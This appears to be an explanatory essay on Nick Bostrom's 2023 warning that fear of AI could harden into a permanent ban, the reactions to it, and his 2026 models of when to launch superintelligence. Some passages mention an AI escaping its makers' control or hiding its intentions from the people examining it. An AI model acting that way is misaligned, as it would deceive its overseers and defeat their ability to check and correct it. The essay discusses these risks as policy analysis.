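# Nick Bostrom's 2023 warning that fear of AI could go too far

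## What Bostrom said in 2023 and the argument behind it

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who has written about threats to humanity's survival since the early 2000s. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group on such threats at the University of Oxford. It closed in April 2024, as Tom Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the argument that a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field might escape its makers' control and end humanity. In November 2023, he told the British opinion site UnHerd that he had also begun to worry that people might come to fear AI so much that they never built its advanced forms.

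ChatGPT was then about a year old. On 30 October President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and on 1 and 2 November the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety. Bostrom mentioned both in the interview as signs of how quickly opinion had changed. Until recently, he said, most people had treated the dangers of advanced AI as science fiction, and no top policymaker would have bothered with them. He attributed the change mainly to the technology, because people had seen for themselves how much each version of OpenAI's GPT models improved on the last.

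### How a failure to build AI could be a catastrophe

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His 2023 warning rests on the second half of that definition. The 2002 paper calls disasters of this kind "crunches", in which people go on living but can never develop into anything much beyond what they are.

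In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom relabelled the category "permanent stagnation" and measured it against technological maturity. A mature civilisation has close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. He listed large-scale space colonisation, the redesign of human biology and the construction of superintelligent minds among its abilities. On his account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it survives but never reaches that level, even if nobody dies early.

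He also described how this might happen without a collapse. Progress could level off because a stable global regime blocks further technology, and ubiquitous surveillance might make that regime impossible to overthrow. Bostrom counted a civilisation as mature if it could easily and quickly develop the missing technologies whenever it decided to, so a world that knows how to build superintelligence and freely chooses not to has not stagnated in his sense, as long as it can still reverse that choice. He also thought stagnation would be hard to sustain, because the longer the period, the more likely it is that something ends the plateau, through either further progress or decline.

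Not everyone accepts that stagnation belongs in the same class as extinction. *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that nearly every moral outlook gives reasons to prevent extinction, while the case against stagnation depends on what one thinks a desirable future contains. The scholarly chapter *Democratising Risk* calls Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian" because they belong to an approach that treats failing to realise humanity's full potential value as a catastrophe in itself. Someone who would be content with a long and decent human future without superintelligence can agree with Bostrom about every fact and still not think it a disaster if superintelligence is never built.

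### The interview

Florence Read, the interviewer, first asked Bostrom what he meant by existential risk. He defined it informally as the risk that human history ends too soon, or that people get permanently stuck in a radically worse state than they could have had, such as a worldwide surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The fall of a civilisation might not count, because the damage has to last indefinitely and another civilisation could rise hundreds or thousands of years later.

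Most of what followed concerned the harm AI could do. Bostrom said governments had been able to collect phone calls and messages for decades, but somebody still had to read them. AI could analyse everybody's political opinions at once, work out what each citizen thought of the current leader, and write a different persuasive message for each person. With facial recognition, gait recognition and credit card records added, a government would have a good idea of what people were doing and what they intended to do next. A sufficiently powerful regime might use all this to make itself immune to overthrow.

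Read then asked whether an AI could become harmful without a human directing it. Bostrom said this was the separate problem of alignment, which is how to make an arbitrarily powerful system do what its builders intend. He explained that this is difficult because a method that works on today's systems has to keep working once systems are smarter than their makers and nobody can follow what they are doing or why. People might have to get that right on the first try. He had said earlier that he saw no clear barrier to AI reaching this level within a year or two, though he did not say this was the most likely outcome. He welcomed the testing that AI companies had started to do before releasing new models, and wanted alignment solved before superintelligence arrives.

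Bostrom gave the warning near the end, when Read asked about the best case. He replied that the upsides were enormous and that it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI, because all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He said the transition would carry major risks and require great care. But in the last year or so he had started "slightly worrying" that the new attention to those risks might overshoot and leave the world in what he called a permafrost, where nobody ever develops the technology. He still thought this was unlikely, but less unlikely than a year before.

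Bostrom feared that social pressure could lead to something close to a permanent ban on AI. People move in herds, he said, and AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything positive about it. Humanity might then die out from some other cause, perhaps synthetic biology, without ever having taken the chance on AI. He still said twice that there should be more concern than there was, but he placed the best level slightly above the level at the time and wanted concern to stop rising there.

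In November 2023, Bostrom thought the level of concern about AI was slightly too low, but that it could become too high by rising only a little past the right level, which left little room for error. He didn't say how to measure concern, how anyone could tell when it had reached the right level, or who would stop it from rising further.

### Two versions of the same conversation

UnHerd posted the video on 10 November 2023 and, two days later, an edited text that leaves out a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is worried that it could cause human extinction, reproduced a longer transcript of the video's final part in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023). He estimates that Bostrom spent about the first four-fifths of the video on existential risk before warning that fear of AI could go too far.

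The most important cut removed Bostrom's reason why a ban might last. In the edited text, stigma leads to a permanent ban, but Bostrom doesn't explain what would make it permanent. In the video, he connected the stigma to the tools of surveillance, propaganda and censorship he had described earlier, and suggested that whatever orthodoxy prevailed in five or ten years might get "locked in somehow". On this account, weaker AI, of the kind governments could soon have, would help enforce a lasting refusal to build the stronger kind. This is close to the unshakeable regime in his 2013 paper. Without this explanation, the word "permafrost" is hard to defend, since ordinary moral panics pass.

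Bostrom also explained in the video why he had grown more worried. He said that if the past year's change in public and policymaker attitudes were repeated in each of the next few years, the world would "pretty much be there", at a permanent ban. The edited text mentions the ban but omits this condition. The projection is weak evidence because it extrapolates from a single unusual year, in which a large audience first encountered capable chatbots. Bostrom presented it as a conditional and continued to call the outcome unlikely.

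Only the longer version includes Bostrom's reply when Read proposed a Goldilocks level of feeling about AI, neither too much nor too little. Bostrom said he worried that public concern was like "a big wrecking ball" that nobody can control in a fine-grained way. A social media post of 11 November, which The Daily Beast reproduced in *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, also attributes the image to him. This lack of control would make it harder to stop concern at the right level.

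The other is his answer when Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk. He began with "Yeah," but then gave reasons that mostly vindicate the focus. For decades, he said, about 10,000 people had been building AI while "like five or something" thought about how to control it if the builders succeeded. Now that others had recognised the problem, there was perhaps less need to add to the concern. Read suggested that the doomers' work was done. Bostrom would not go that far, because some people were still dismissing the risks and AI was more dangerous than most had realised. As a whole, the answer describes work that was worth doing and has since become less urgent. This is why the "yeah" puzzled Mowshowitz, and the reports that Bostrom had recanted rely heavily on that one word.

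### Why the order of technologies matters

Bostrom also didn't want AI put off indefinitely because other dangerous technologies are on the way. This is the most developed argument in the interview. In 2002 he had already listed badly programmed superintelligence as a danger alongside engineered viruses and molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines the size of bacteria that could copy themselves and eat up the biosphere. He told Read that he would like AI to come before any radical revolution in biotechnology. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, it might kill everyone. If it doesn't, nanotechnology comes next and might do so, and after that people still have to face AI. If AI comes first, it might kill everyone too, but if it doesn't, he thought it would "handle the biotech and nanotech risks", so people would have to survive one danger instead of three.

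Bostrom gave no figures, but invented ones make his argument easier to follow. Suppose biotechnology carries a 10% chance of ending humanity, nanotechnology another 10%, and AI 20%. If AI comes last, humanity must survive all three. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, so the total risk is about 35%. If AI comes first and then removes the other two dangers entirely, the total risk is AI's own 20%.

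Waiting would give people time to make AI safer, but with these numbers, AI's risk would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2% for waiting to improve the overall chance of survival. This is because the chance of surviving the first two technologies is only 81%, while the other route offers an 80% chance of survival overall. If AI's risk had started below 19%, no amount of preparation could make up for the dangers of the first two technologies.

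The result is sensitive to the inputs, as a few variations show. All the figures are again invented, and the last column gives the level to which waiting must reduce AI's risk to be worthwhile.

| Assumption | Total risk, AI first | Total risk, AI last | Waiting pays if AI's risk falls below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case: 10%, 10% and 20% | 20% | 35% | 1.2% |
| AI removes only half of each other risk | 28% | 35% | 11% |
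| AI's risk is 50% | 50% | 60% | 38% |
| The other two risks are 1% each | 20% | 22% | 18% |

In the last row, a modest improvement in AI safety is enough to justify waiting. So the argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks that the other technologies are very dangerous, that they will arrive fairly soon, and that a superintelligence that spares humanity will also protect it from those technologies.

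Mowshowitz accepts that advanced AI could help against other existential risks, but he disputes the timing. Unless AI speeds up synthetic biology or nanotechnology, he expects decades to pass before either worries him more than nuclear war. He also thinks that AI makes these dangers worse now and will continue to do so until roughly the arrival of AGI, an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. If he is right, pursuing AI first adds some biological risk, which the simple sum leaves out. One commenter on his post objected that settlements away from Earth would also protect humanity against a pandemic or runaway nanotechnology, without being an existential risk themselves, so AI should get credit only for what it adds beyond such measures. Another wanted AI to come last, so that the lesser revolutions could serve as practice for the greatest one.

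The arithmetic also treats each danger as fixed, whatever technologies came before it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's idea that discovery is like drawing balls from an urn that may hold a fatal one, drops that assumption: some technologies change the risks of others, and only certain orders of discovery are dangerous. Bostrom himself gave an example in 2002, when he wrote that medical nanotechnology might eventually put worries about biological weapons to rest. If one technology can remove the danger of another in this way, AI does not necessarily have to come first.

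In the interview, Bostrom added that the matter is "more complicated than that" because people need some time to prepare for AI. The starting case compares AI now with AI after two technological revolutions, but few people who call for a pause want to wait that long. If a pause of a few years exposed humanity to a 2% chance of destruction from other causes (another invented number), it would still improve the overall chance of survival if it cut the risk from AI from 20% to 18%. The same reasoning that counts against waiting a thousand years can therefore favour a short delay, provided people use the time well.

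The thousand-year wait was Bostrom's own example of where an overshoot might lead, and he objected that civilisation would probably not stay on track for that long. The lost time itself mattered little by his earlier standards. In 2013 he had called even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the whole future that humanity might have. But a ban that could never be lifted would already be an existential catastrophe by his definition, so anyone who shares his view of what the future is for would prefer even a very risky attempt at AI to a ban that was certain to last for ever. No real ban is certain to last for ever, so how much the warning matters in practice depends on how likely a ban is to outlast the fear that produced it.

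## How supporters and critics read the warning

Within a day of the video's release, people who wanted AI built faster were sharing the interview as evidence that Bostrom had changed his mind. Jordan Chase-Young posted a long transcript of its final part on X, writing that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk" and now worries that a "fearful herd mentality" will lead people to crush AI. On 11 November the economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post from his blog, Marginal Revolution (2023), with only the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". *Bostrom Goes Unheard* explains that the joke refers to the technology investor Peter Thiel, who had called Bostrom the Antichrist more than once. Writers who were worried about extinction replied that they already believed most of what Bostrom had said.

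### The case that Bostrom changed his mind

Chase-Young's version has some support in the transcript. Bostrom answered "Yeah" when Read asked about regret, and he now saw perhaps less need for anyone to add to the concern. He could think it was nearly time to stop warning people and still believe he had been right to warn them. Advocates of faster development had reason to welcome his remarks, because his book had popularized the fear of superintelligence and he now shared one of their main worries.

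But Chase-Young's announcement leaves out that Bostrom still wanted more concern and thought a permanent ban unlikely. It also presents a possibility as a certainty. Even the "yeah" is weak evidence that Bostrom agreed. When Read suggested moments later that the doomers' work was done, he also began his answer with "Yeah", then disagreed with her. He seems to start answers with the word whether or not he agrees.

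Mowshowitz called the announcement "highly misleading", though he didn't call it a lie, and he thanked Chase-Young for supplying the transcript. He accepted Bostrom's regret as stated but couldn't make sense of it, since by Bostrom's own account it had been right to raise concern from 2014 until at least the middle of 2023. His best guess was that Bostrom regretted having talked only about the risks of AI and never about the risk of overshoot. That regret would make sense, but Bostrom didn't express it, and his answer gives no example of anything he would have done differently.

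The Daily Beast ran the fullest version of the story on 23 November, under the headline "AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It: They're Going Too Far". Its author, Louis Anslow, curates Pessimists Archive, a project on the history of technophobia. Three days earlier, according to The Daily Beast's list of his articles, he had blamed "AI doomerism" for the firing of OpenAI's chief executive. The subtitle of the 23 November article calls the interview an "about-face", but Anslow correctly reports that Bostrom thought concern was still too low. He then criticises Bostrom for thinking overshoot less likely than an AI that turns on humanity, a danger Anslow regards as science fiction. If Bostrom had made an about-face, Anslow would have had no need to criticise him for this. The article also names no second doomer who had admitted anything. It presents the other two it discusses, Eliezer Yudkowsky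 and Tristan Harris, as not having changed their minds.

Anslow's better argument, which doesn't depend on what Bostrom meant, is that stories of extinction are troubling because "almost everything is worth sacrificing to avoid it", as he writes in The Daily Beast. Extinction would destroy everything people value, so even a small chance of it can outweigh any ordinary benefit, and someone who reasons this way has no obvious limit on what to give up. Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, had said he would rather his late mother had gone without a life-saving treatment than have it come from a powerful but destructive AI. In 2019, Bostrom himself had imagined a "freedom tag", a necklace covered in cameras that everyone would wear so that the authorities could stop anybody from developing a catastrophic technology.

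This kind of reasoning is dangerous, but Harris is a poor example of it. In his hypothetical, the AI that cures the patient also destroys everyone else, and refusing such a cure is hardly fanatical. Bostrom's case is more awkward for Anslow, who raises the danger only to argue against caution. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, so the same reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice to make sure that AI gets built.

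The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent of AI-risk concern, replied only "FFS", an exasperated expletive, and didn't claim Bostrom as a convert. Mowshowitz thought this was the only response he had seen from that side that didn't misdescribe the interview. He took it to mean that Andreessen would accept no compromise.

### The case that he had hardly moved

Mowshowitz thought the regret was the only one of Bostrom's main claims in the final part of the interview that was unusual among people who worry about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field, but its staff member Rob Bensinger wrote in June 2022, more than a year before the interview, that MIRI's leaders thought it would be "the worst catastrophe in history" if humanity never built AGI.

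Bensinger agreed with Bostrom about how bad a permanent ban would be, but he thought society was far more likely to do too little than too much, and that doing too little would do far more harm. He expected some overreaction even if things went well. When people asked him to describe a realistic future in which humanity survives, he usually described one where society is too cautious and takes much too long to build AGI, because real successes are messy. He was also glad that Bostrom had spoken up, since a movement that can discuss its own excesses can change course.

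Bensinger, too, overstated the change in Bostrom's view. He summarised Bostrom as seeing "a strong chance" of overreaction, but Bostrom had called it unlikely. Mowshowitz blamed this on Chase-Young's framing of the transcript, so the claim that Bostrom had recanted seems to have misled some of its critics as well as its supporters.

The transcript fits this second interpretation better than the first, but Bostrom wanted concern about AI to rise slightly and then stop rising, whereas Bensinger wanted it to rise much further and become much more precise. In November 2023, Bensinger would have seen a successful campaign to frighten the public about AI as progress, while Bostrom could soon have come to see it as part of the problem.

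### How bad a ban would be, and how hard to keep

Supporters and critics disagree largely because they estimate the danger differently. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI reported that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. By contrast, Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) argues that a good outcome is plausible by default. Barnett says that GPT-4 already understood and acted on most of the nuances of human morality, that companies have financial reasons to train AI to be kind, and that every relevant country will regulate AI anyway.

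A high estimate of the danger doesn't by itself make a permanent ban attractive. Mowshowitz says he would rather build AGI than give it up forever if the risk of everyone dying were 2%, but not if it were anywhere near 50%. Treated as a simple gamble, his choice implies that a future without AGI would keep more than half the value of one in which AGI goes well. MIRI's leaders, on Bensinger's account, thought it would lose nearly all of that value. If it would lose 95%, then even a 90% risk of extinction is worth taking when the only alternative is a permanent ban, because a 10% chance of the full value is better than a guaranteed 5% of it. So anyone who shares MIRI's views on both the danger and the value of AGI needs the ban to end eventually, after people have used the time to make AI much safer.

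Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could stop AI for that long. He put the chance that humanity never builds AGI at between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not especially hard to build and that civilisation lasts at least a few more decades. He also complained that some advocates of faster development say AI can't be stopped when they want to dismiss a pause, but say it could be stopped all too easily when they want to warn against one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, participants in an organised debate on pausing AI the same year disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would do good, and even what "pause" meant.

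Barnett's view allows for both complaints, because he thinks a pause might be hard to end on purpose and hard to keep up for very long. He gives a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. That is a much weaker condition than holding it back forever, so his figure doesn't contradict Mowshowitz's. Governments might ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning, or regulate it so strictly that nobody can build it. They might also keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after it suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011.

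Barnett thinks governments would extend a pause by default. The main fear is that an AI could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, and he knows of no way to prove that a new system isn't doing so. Companies required to prove this might need decades. Meanwhile, computing power would keep accumulating, so lifting the pause could lead to a sudden jump in what AI can do. A longer pause would increase the potential jump, which would strengthen the case for extending the pause again.

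Barnett concludes that a ban on AI could probably not last more than a few decades without something like a global police state. Barnett compares the problem with tax havens, which survive although most governments want to be rid of them, because each haven gains by defecting. A country that defected from an AI ban could gain far more. The cost of defecting would also keep falling. Barnett thinks it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if an international ban raised it by 1,000%, about a decade of progress would cancel the increase. Better algorithms would make enforcement harder still. One estimate for computer vision, with wide uncertainty, is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every nine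 months, which reduces it roughly ten-thousandfold in ten years.

### Whether too much delay can be undone

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that humanity should much prefer too much caution to too little. In the commenter's view, people who wait too long have a thousand years to notice and correct the mistake, but if they build a misaligned superintelligence, everyone dies. The commenter also saw little reason to expect a taboo on AI to last for ever, because attitudes have changed so often in the past hundred years.

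This is the best argument for erring on the side of caution, and Bostrom challenges its main premise when he worries about lock-in. Under a regime that used AI to enforce the taboo, people who argued for lifting the ban might never be heard. Humanity could also go extinct from another cause while it waits.

The risk from a ban depends heavily on how likely people are to lift it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each decade of a ban brings a 1% chance that another catastrophe ends humanity and a 20% chance that people lift the ban. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then 1 in 21, or about 5%. If lock-in reduces the chance of lifting the ban to 1% a decade, the chance that the catastrophe comes first rises to 50%. The first ban would be a mistake people could probably recover from, but the second would be nearly as final as the commenter's failed superintelligence.

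Laws, treaties and social stigma look much more like the first kind. If Barnett is right that only a police state could hold a ban in place for long, then Bostrom's permafrost requires the world to build one and use it to enforce the ban. Barnett cites East Germany as a warning because decades of communist rule still affect how people there vote. But East Germany was also a police state that fell. Bostrom could fairly answer that its secret police had no AI to read everyone's messages. His scenario would then depend on technology that nobody has yet tried to use in this way on the whole world.

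Mowshowitz is sceptical of such long-lasting lock-in in general and regards the idea as a habit of thought among philosophers who study the far future. He argues that anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe who runs no risk of overreacting must be doing too little. He adds that if overreacting would be about as bad as the catastrophe, anyone who runs no risk of doing too little must be doing too much. Bostrom thinks a permanent ban would be that bad, so on his view a sensible policy has to run some risk of both errors.

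### Whether concern has a single level

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, objected to treating concern as a single level that can be too low or too high. He expected society to overreact and underreact at the same time, taking dramatic measures that achieve little while neglecting simple and useful ones. Governments might, for example, restrict everyday uses of chatbots but let companies keep training ever more powerful models. People would then lose many of the benefits of AI and still face the risk of extinction, and it would be meaningless to ask whether concern was too high or too low.

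Bostrom is open to this objection when he talks about an "optimal level of concern", but elsewhere in the interview he avoids it by asking which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. He could also reply that stigma does rise and fall for a subject as a whole, because once a subject is taboo, people stop distinguishing between its safe and dangerous forms. His image of the wrecking ball suggests he had this in mind.

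Mowshowitz shares the fear but draws a different lesson from it. He argues that society needs less concern when its response is better targeted, because good measures reduce the danger and can replace blunt ones. He therefore asked people who want less alarm to help design precise rules. He would still support blunt measures if they turn out to be the only option.

Bostrom didn't tell anyone to stop campaigning. But if concern will rise anyway as AI improves, and nobody can control it, then more campaigning makes it more likely to go too far. Mowshowitz presumes that this is Bostrom's view and finds it coherent, but he disagrees. He doesn't expect concern to reach the level needed unless people keep campaigning, and he expects fears that grow without campaigning to focus on the wrong dangers.

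## How the warning fits Bostrom's work from 2003 to 2026

Twenty years before the UnHerd interview, Bostrom argued for building superintelligence soon. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he describes a machine that converts the Earth into paperclip factories because well-meaning programmers gave it the wrong goal. He also writes that a superintelligence with philanthropic goals could end disease and poverty and let people live indefinitely. In the last section, he considers whether to speed up or delay its development and concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

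His reason was the argument about the order of technologies that he later gave Read. But in 2003 he also thought that if superintelligence was feasible, people would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to take the gamble at some point anyway. By 2023 he was less sure of that, though his opinion of what superintelligence was worth had not changed.

In another 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took an impersonal view, which judges a choice by its effects on everyone who might ever exist. On this view, every year of delay loses a vast number of possible future lives. But he thought safety mattered far more than speed, because the future could be so long that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He gave speed more weight on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, because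 those people die while they wait. The two papers are compatible, since *Ethical Issues* favours speed only as a way to lower the total risk.

*Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". That qualification left room for the person-affecting argument that Bostrom made at length in 2026. Before he spoke to UnHerd, he had told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the task was to channel concern about AI, and that he feared people would portray its developers as villains. This fear is close to the stigma he described in 2023, but it did not extend to a permanent ban.

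In his next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if machines did all the work and nobody lacked anything. He said the book did not reflect a change in his view of the risks. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suggests that, in retrospect, the book and an interview Bostrom gave in October 2025 may have been hints of what was coming.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

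The abstract of Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on Marginal Revolution in February 2026. In the paper, Bostrom (2026) objects to writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and he compares it to surgery instead. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the chances add up. An operation carries a much higher immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. He argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and disease.

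Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If it is launched and goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

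The threshold is so high because the potential gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

### How long to wait

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next lets safety improve with time. In his model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1 in 40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful one. Safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so a starting risk p₀ falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g).

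Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the safety work done in that year raises the chance of success proportionally by more than the share of people who die in it, roughly 2.5%. In Bostrom's equations, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table gives this risk level for three rates of progress, along with the best delays for several starting risks.

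| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk is down to | Delay from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch AI sooner. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, it is best to launch at once, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Very fast progress also favors a short delay, because the work is soon done. A long wait makes sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

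Bostrom then adds complications, some of which lengthen the best delay while others shorten it. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay was eight months. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it grows to 2.6 years, because most of the 1,400 years then count for little. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If, in addition, people care less about an extra year the more years they already have, the best delay is 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still about 18%.

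The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving their interests extra weight would favour an earlier launch. Effective anti-ageing treatments that didn't depend on superintelligence would favour a later one, because people would have more time to wait for AI to become safer.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

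In the models so far, every year of safety work is equally useful. Bostrom expects the work to be most useful just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, safety work in this period removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

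Suppose AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. Once AGI exists, the best pause before releasing it is about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, it would be best to build it immediately and then pause for about 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be developed quickly and then released carefully.

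This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom chose those rates for illustration. If researchers learn less from having the real system than he supposes, hurrying towards it gives up years of preparation for little benefit. The advice also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom himself puts any AI company's lead over its rivals at a few months, so no company could pause for 1.3 years without being overtaken. Governments would probably have to impose a pause that long, or companies agree to it.

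He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers can test it. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, in the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The best plan is then a rule for deciding when to launch based on test results, with no fixed date. Bostrom adds that such tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

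### How a pause could go wrong

In the later sections, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. Work might also shift to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. Like Barnett, Bostrom fears a sudden jump in AI's abilities once the pause ends.

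The last item on the list is the permafrost from his 2023 warning, in which a pause that people first accept as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He mentioned surveillance and propaganda as causes in 2023, and now adds a more ordinary one, procrastination. Governments could put off AI each time the agreed date arrived, just as a swimmer who has resolved to go in may balk at the cold water on every attempt. Even if nobody procrastinates, each generation of decision-makers might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

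Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over when to end the delay. He therefore finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that pause ends once a rival catches up. Government moratoriums could last longer. He thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, since work could not continue anywhere.

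He gives no probabilities for any of these harms, and some of them exclude each other. If AI work continues in secret or in other countries, the pause is unlikely to prevent superintelligence for ever. He recognises this conflict, saying that a global ban without tight enforcement would leave AI to the least cooperative states. He also names possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as an alternative to pausing. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

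### What the model leaves out

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, and answered criticism there. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called it "deeply sociopathic" to base society's decisions on a view that gives no weight to future people. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality.

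Habryka's historical argument is too strong. Even in the simplest model, a gamble is worth taking only if it has at least about a 3% chance of success, and no earlier generation had such a chance of living 1,400 years. But he is right that the calculation treats extinction only as a large number of early deaths. The result would be the same if everyone alive expected to be the last generation anyway.

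Even a modest concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. One commenter recalculated it for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the extra wait reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and people alive today would still expect to live for 1,008 years on average.

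Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He wanted to see what it implies because he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories each have some influence. In earlier papers he had done the same for the impersonal view, which he thinks is even further from how governments make decisions. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis in the 2026 paper but set it aside, and wrote that it "might never get done".

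This is a reasonable defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the presentation, because, as Habryka pointed out, Bostrom often leaves out the condition. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count. Unlike a failed operation, a failed launch would also prevent those generations from ever living.

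The 97% figure raises a similar problem. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter pointed out that killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each would then count as worthwhile under the simplest model. Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to say he had shown a 97% risk to be "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy rises, and it ignores fairness, among other things. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to develop. But the paper presents the figure under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers who quote it that way have some excuse. When Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper as a vague argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

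Häggström accuses Bostrom of accelerationism, the belief that people should develop AI as fast as they can, though he accepts that Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction. He objects that Bostrom uses the person-affecting view as a "deniability clause", which lets him publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

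On LessWrong, Bostrom had answered a similar objection from Kulveit by saying that one can weigh the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That explains why consent is missing from the models, but it doesn't show that consent is unimportant. The charge of accelerationism is partly fair, since Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly. But "full speed ahead" is a poor summary of his view, because he wants developers to be ready to stop just before the most dangerous step.

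The larger change since 2003 is in which delays Bostrom gives reasons to fear. On the impersonal view, only a permanent ban is a catastrophe, and a century of waiting hardly matters if it makes AI safer. On the person-affecting view, a hundred-year ban is almost as bad as a permanent one, because nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended. Bostrom hasn't said how much weight he gives each view. If he gives the person-affecting view much weight, he has reason to oppose many delays that his earlier arguments would have supported.

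### The interviews of 2026

In May 2026 Bostrom spoke to the French newspaper Le Monde, which reportedly ran the interview under a headline about the pendulum swinging too far. That would go beyond what he told UnHerd, when he still wanted slightly more concern about AI. But newspapers usually write their own headlines, so this one is weak evidence that he now thinks there is already too much concern.

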